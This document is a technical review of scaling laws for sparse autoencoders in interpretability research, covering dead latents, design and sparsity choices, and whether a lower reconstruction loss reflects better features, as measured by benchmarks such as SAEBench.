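Anthropic's January 2025 recipe adds a small penalty on inactive latents that pushes them towards their activation threshold. It also sets the initial biases so that each of the n latents is active on a fraction 10,000/n of tokens, which makes about 10,000 latents active per token at the start, whatever the dictionary size. Anthropic found the penalty extremely helpful, although it had not tested every part of the recipe separately.

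Wang and colleagues link dead latents to activations that use only some of their dimensions. By their measure, attention outputs use about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream, so randomly initialized latents point partly in directions where the activations vary little. They therefore initialize all latents within the highest-variance directions, using 768 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1 8B. They also switch to SparseAdam, which updates a latent only when it receives a gradient, whereas Adam keeps moving it with leftover momentum. Together, these changes cut the dead fraction from 87% to below 1% in a million-latent SAE trained on attention outputs. However, Wang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed from 16,000 to a million latents, while the 1/√n rule would lower it eightfold, so too high a rate may have caused some of the 87%.

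Their results also show that an SAE with fewer dead latents can have a higher loss. On the attention output of layer 7, an SAE with 32,768 latents had only 98 dead when trained with AuxK, and its normalised MSE was 0.298. With the new initialisation it had 5,308 dead but a lower error, 0.289. The latents that AuxK revives evidently contribute little. A large SAE can therefore have hardly any dead latents and still have a higher loss than the one predicted from small SAEs. The 67% figure above is only a rough estimate because it treats all live latents as equally useful.

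Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that some latents are dead before training begins. If μ is the mean activation, a latent with encoder direction w initially computes

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every token. If it is very negative, the latent never activates, and if it is very positive, the latent takes one of the k places on almost every token. They measure the severity of the problem with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. When γ is large, the fraction of latents that never get one of the k places in a sample of 100,000 tokens is about

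Φ(t − 4.26/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This fraction rises with dictionary size. For γ = 4 and k = 32, the formula gives 560 live latents out of 16,384 and 3,200 out of 16.8 million. The larger dictionary has 1,024 times as many latents but starts with only about six times as many live ones.

Many of these latents revive during training. In simulations with γ = 20, those that were dead because other latents outranked them for the top k recovered within about 200,000 steps, or 800 million tokens. Those with permanently negative inputs recovered only as the SAE's bias learned the mean, and AuxK did not speed this up. With γ at 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. Starting the bias at the centre of the activations avoids the problem. On ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary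 training, about 25% with AuxK and almost none with a centred bias.

A team can calculate γ from a sample of activations before training. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tested, though with far smaller dictionaries than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. In a few layers, mostly in protein and genomic models, centring was not enough because the activations varied in very few directions. Rescaling all directions to equal variance revived the latents there. But rescaling changes what the reconstruction error measures, so a team can't put rescaled and ordinary runs on the same curve.

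Dead latents can also distort a single contour, because they take time to revive. In OpenAI's tests with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally declined if the SAE had AuxK, tied initialisation or both. The largest dictionaries on a contour train on the fewest tokens and may stop before this recovery, which would raise the right-hand side of the U. Recording the number of live latents in every run will show whether this is happening. A short pilot run at the full planned width can also show whether many latents die before the team commits its budget.

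### Activation function and sparsity

Gao and colleagues found that, with 128 active latents, the loss fell more steeply with dictionary size for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The gap widens with scale, so a team can't run its sweep with ReLU SAEs and multiply the forecast by a constant to predict the loss of a TopK SAE.

Shrinkage under the L1 penalty may be part of the reason, since a larger dictionary does not remove it. Gao and colleagues recalculated the best strengths for the latents that were already active, but this closed only part of the gap, so the two designs must also differ in which latents they activate or in the directions they learn.

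Anthropic repeated the comparison in June 2024 and confirmed that TopK and Gated SAEs have lower error than L1 SAEs at the same sparsity. The designs also differ in how often individual latents are active. A Gated SAE with 37 active latents per token had 4,998 latents that were active on more than one token in a thousand, while an L1 SAE with 38 active latents per token had 360.

Under an L1 penalty, the number of active latents can change even when the coefficient is fixed. In an example from Anthropic, a dictionary half the size of another had 30% fewer active latents and almost the same error. Across Anthropic's three residual-stream SAEs with different penalties, 30% fewer active latents went with an error 13 to 24% higher. By this rough estimate, the smaller dictionary would have had a clearly lower error than the larger one at equal sparsity, but an isoFLOP plot would show the two runs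 as about equal.

Templeton and colleagues used the same L1 coefficient for all three of their SAEs and reported only that each averaged fewer than 300 active latents, so readers can't tell how much sparsity changed between 1 million and 34 million latents. *SAEBench* (2025) compares SAE designs at widths from 4,000 to 65,000. Sparsity also differs between the designs in its width plots, so it presents these plots as evidence of trends and not as a ranking.

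Fixing k removes the drift in L0. A team that prefers a sparsity penalty can train each dictionary size with several coefficients and interpolate to a common L0, as Gao and colleagues did for their ReLU SAEs. It should compare only finished runs, because the penalty may change during training. In Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, the penalty rises linearly until the last step, so a checkpoint from halfway through has been trained with at most half the final penalty.

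### Subject model, layer and data

Producing activations takes much less compute with a small language model, so a team might want to run its sweep on one and apply the law to a larger model. Gao and colleagues tested this on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active latents, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their width exponents were worse. A law fitted to a small model would therefore underestimate a large model's loss, and by more as the dictionary grows.

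Koriagin and colleagues found a similar difference in loss level between two open models. Sparse autoencoders with 32,000 latents, 32 of them active, had a normalised MSE of 0.204 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.257 on Qwen3-8B.

Such comparisons work only at equal sparsity. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compared public SAEs and found the opposite pattern, with lower error on larger models. The SAE for the largest model, Gemma 2 2B, had 0.03% of its latents active at a time, while the SAE for the smallest, Pythia 70M, had 0.00026%. The paper attributes the pattern to this difference.

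The law also changes between layers of one model, so Zaher and colleagues fitted each layer separately. Even at a single layer, the loss depends on the type of text. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings at layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B on three kinds of text and tested each on more text of the same kind. The normalised MSE was 0.285 for Python code, 0.320 for web pages and 0.333 for mathematics. The gap between code and mathematics is larger than the improvement from quadrupling the dictionary on web pages at the same training length. A sweep on web text therefore can't predict the loss of a large SAE trained on a mixture with much more code.

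Preprocessing must also match. OpenAI scales every activation vector to length one, while Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by a single constant, so longer vectors have more influence on the loss. The large run should repeat activations about as often as the sweep did, unless the law accounts for repetition. The team should also use the same formula to count compute in both.

### Conditions and checks

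| Condition | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate suits each size | Largest converging rate falls as 1/√n | Predict the best rate for the largest contour, then test rates around it |
| Same batch size and clipping | Both change L(C) but hardly change L(n) | Halve the batch at the smallest budget and retune the rate |
| Steady fraction of dead latents | Rose from 2% to 65% in Anthropic's SAEs | Count live latents in every run and try a short pilot at full width |
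| Same activation function | TopK has a steeper slope than ReLU at 128 active latents | Use the final design for the whole sweep |
| Same sparsity | L0 fell 30% with almost no change in error | Fix k, or interpolate to a common L0 |
| Same subject model and layer | Larger models need more latents and have worse exponents | Refit the law on the target layer |
| Same text and preprocessing | Error of 0.285 on code and 0.333 on mathematics | Use one mixture for the sweep, the final run and the evaluation |

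## What a predicted loss says about the features

Researchers train SAEs to find interpretable features, but reconstruction error measures their success only indirectly. A correct forecast of the loss helps them only if an SAE with a lower loss also has better latents. OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on this in 2024, and later tests suggest the answer depends on how researchers lower the loss.

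### A larger dictionary is a looser bottleneck

Gao and colleagues called the compute frontier "arguably unprincipled" and argued that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair. The error is informative only because the SAE has to represent each activation vector with a few latents, and this constraint loosens as the dictionary grows.

By a rough count of information, a thousandfold larger dictionary loosens the bottleneck about as much as doubling k, the number of active latents. There are about 2^330 ways to choose 32 active latents from a dictionary of 16,384, so the choice can convey up to 330 bits. Enlarging the dictionary to 16.8 million latents raises this to 650 bits, while keeping the smaller dictionary and doubling k to 64 raises it to 600. This count ignores how strongly each latent is active and is not a published result. Losses at different k are not comparable, so comparisons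 between very different dictionary sizes deserve similar caution.

Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent (k = 1), which reconstructs every activation vector perfectly. Each latent represents a single direction and so doesn't show what different activations have in common. They note that, with their initialisation, an infinitely wide TopK autoencoder is already optimal before training.

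A month earlier, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had written that there is no gold standard for judging a dictionary, but that their training loss is a useful proxy if the L1 coefficient is reasonable. With a coefficient of 5, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, fewer active latents per token, and fewer dead or degenerate latents. They also called the loss imperfect and said that another coefficient or objective might give a better proxy.

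Anthropic's loss includes a sparsity penalty, but the penalty does not rule out OpenAI's extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE. If the decoder columns have length one, the L1 norm of the latents is at least the length of the reconstruction, and a single latent pointing in the right direction reaches that minimum. The infinitely wide SAE would therefore have the lowest possible penalty for its reconstruction. Anthropic's argument rests on experience with dictionaries of practical size, and even there the tendency had exceptions. As the dictionaries grew, the loss fell but the share of dead latents rose sharply.

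### Effect on the subject model's predictions

One way to test whether an SAE keeps what matters is to replace the subject model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much the model's prediction loss increases. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between reconstruction error and this increase when they varied dictionary size and kept sparsity fixed. A team that measures this relation in its small runs can therefore use a forecast of reconstruction error to forecast the increase in prediction loss.

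The conversion applies only to one SAE design at one sparsity. On GPT-2 small, with 128 active latents, TopK SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than other designs with the same reconstruction error. When Gao and colleagues raised k, the number of active latents, far above its training value after training, the reconstruction became substantially worse, but the effect on predictions was milder.

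When they substituted their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*)/(H₀ − H)

Here H is the subject model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstructions, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. Zeros do so much damage that almost any SAE scores well. Suppose H is 2 and H₀ is 12. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.2 then recovers 98%. But with the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for loss against parameter count, that 10% increase in loss corresponds to a language model with less than a third as many parameters.

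Normalised MSE can mislead in a similar way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which a few extremely large activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can then explain 99.96% of the variance, for a normalised MSE of 0.0004, and still miss 33% of the variance in the other directions. A loss forecast for such a model mostly predicts how well the SAE will reconstruct that one direction.

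Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. At the same sparsity, this reduced the error on the remaining variance by up to 33.9% and the damage to the subject model by up to 44%. A team can check for the problem before its sweep by measuring how much of the variance lies along the largest principal component.

### How the latents change with dictionary size

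Gao and colleagues also tested the latents directly. For 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. They also checked whether simple patterns of tokens could explain when a latent was active, and how many of the model's outputs changed when they removed one latent. On GPT-2 small, all three measures generally improved with dictionary size, although Gao and colleagues describe the classification measure as quite noisy.

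Raising k, the number of active latents, lowers reconstruction error but had mixed effects on the features. Token-pattern explanations got worse, removing a latent affected fewer outputs, and classification scores improved and then declined. A lower loss was therefore a better sign of feature quality when it came from a larger dictionary than when it came from more active latents.

*SAEBench* covers more designs and measures. It introduces over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, and scores them on eight measures. It also evaluates Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. The table combines the main results for Gemma models.

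| Measure | What it tests | In wider dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The subject model's predictions with reconstructed activations | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when it is active | Better |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent detects a known concept | Little change |
| Feature absorption | Whether the latent for a general concept misses some cases | Worse |
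| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant concept | Worse for most designs |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class leaves other classes alone | Worse in Gemma Scope |

The SAEs trained for *SAEBench* all saw 500 million tokens, so the wider ones used more compute. On an isoFLOP contour, wider dictionaries get fewer tokens, so the trends could differ.

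Some of the measures are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the suite he had helped develop, partly with artificial activations whose features were known. SCR scored an SAE with perfect latents below 11 of 35 trained ones. TPP scores often fell as training continued, and at the usual setting they had almost no correlation with how well the latents matched the true features. Chanin recommends using neither measure, so their decline with width is weak evidence that wider dictionaries are worse. Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAE was expected to represent. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure.

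The improvement in automated interpretability is also hard to interpret. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some weights held at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. One version let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction was at least 0.8. At that limit, a unit-length direction has a learned component of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction, so this version could still learn a good deal. Even so, a high score on these measures is not strong evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

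Reconstruction error is a precise measure. When Chanin compared checkpoints of several SAEs, no other measure separated them as clearly. In a comparison of four similar designs, only 7 of 34 scores differed between designs by more than random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, the best design changed with each of the three training seeds. A small change in the loss, although hard to interpret, is therefore easy to detect, whereas a small change in most direct measures of the latents may be noise.

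### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. For example, an SAE could represent a pig by activating both a "mammal" latent and a "pig" latent, but it activates fewer latents if the "pig" latent's direction also includes the mammal part. The "mammal" latent then means "mammal, except pigs", so someone who uses it to find every mention of a mammal will miss the pigs, with no warning.

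Absorption can lower the loss. In a TopK autoencoder, using one latent instead of two for pigs frees the other to reconstruct something else. Training therefore rewards absorption, and a larger dictionary has more specific latents that can take over from general ones. In *SAEBench*, absorption got worse with width for every design, though only slightly for one. *HiPACE* (2026) cites the same trend from the study that introduced absorption.

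*SAEBench* measures absorption with the first letters of words. For each letter, a classifier trained on the subject model's activations finds the direction that represents "starts with this letter". The benchmark then identifies the main latents for the letter and calculates, for each word, what fraction of the SAE's output along that direction comes from other latents. If the main latents supply three units and others supply one, the word's absorption score is 0.25. The test covers only spelling, so absorption among more abstract concepts could change differently with width.

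The Matryoshka SAE largely avoided the problem. Its training loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each using a longer portion of the same list of latents. The shortest portion has to reconstruct activations by itself, so its latents tend to represent general concepts. If it contains a "mammal" latent but no "pig" latent, the "mammal" latent has to activate on pigs.

In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs had worse reconstructions than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. But with 40 to 200 active latents, they had the best scores for absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a person or place without altering others. A team that chose between these designs by predicted loss would have rejected Matryoshka SAEs, even though they had the least absorption.

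Absorption can also vary independently of the loss within one SAE design. Koriagin and colleagues ran *SAEBench* on 24 of the SAEs from their study of repeated activations, all trained on 640 million tokens. More varied data improved the explained variance, but absorption rose in the SAEs with 32,000 and 64,000 latents. Sparse probing scores barely changed. The changes in absorption were small, and each setting had only one run at a single layer, so the result does not establish that varied data is harmful, but it does mean a team can't assume absorption will improve along with the reconstruction.

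### Tests with known features

Artificial activations let researchers compare an SAE's loss directly with the number of true features it finds. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all recovered features were among the most common.

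This is a harsh test because 20 active features interfere far more in 100 dimensions than they would in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1 8B. The gap may not be the same size in language models, but even a gap this large would not show up in the loss. Koriagin and colleagues' TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on Llama had almost identical errors.

*SynthSAEBench* uses a less crowded space of 768 dimensions and includes features that are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, despite their poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, reconstructed the inputs well but matched the features poorly. They lowered the error by exploiting the overlap between feature directions. This weakens the case for using extra compute on a better encoder, since it may lower the error without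 improving the latents.

These tests show that SAEs with equal losses can have very different latents. But they compare different designs at one dictionary size, so they do not show that latents get worse when a single design is scaled up, as in a scaling law.

### Using a loss forecast to make decisions

A loss forecast is most reliable as a guide when dictionary size, sparsity and design are fixed. A team can then use it to choose how long to train, compare learning rates, and spot a run that has gone wrong. If the goal is to preserve the subject model's predictions, the team can also use the forecast and the measured power law to decide whether a larger budget is worthwhile.

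Choosing the dictionary size is harder. The minimum of an isoFLOP curve gives the size with the lowest error, but comparing sizes by error favours wide dictionaries because they have a looser bottleneck, and absorption tends to increase with width. The minimum is flat, so a team that finds better latents in smaller dictionaries can use one with little increase in error.

A loss forecast can't determine the best design or number of active latents. A team has to measure the latents for each option, and it should do so at several sizes because the ranking may change with size. In *SAEBench*, the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on measures of how well latents separate concepts grew with dictionary size. A predicted average error also doesn't show whether the SAE will have a latent for a particular concept, especially a rare one.

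The small runs in an isoFLOP sweep can supply many of these measurements. An early version of *SAEBench* took about 65 minutes per SAE on one consumer graphics card, plus 107 minutes of setup, for SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. At that rate, evaluating a sweep of 25 SAEs would take about 29 hours, or longer with larger dictionaries. Repeating a few runs with different seeds would show which differences are larger than the noise. If absorption is still rising at the largest size in the sweep, the final run will probably have more of it, even if the loss matches the forecast.
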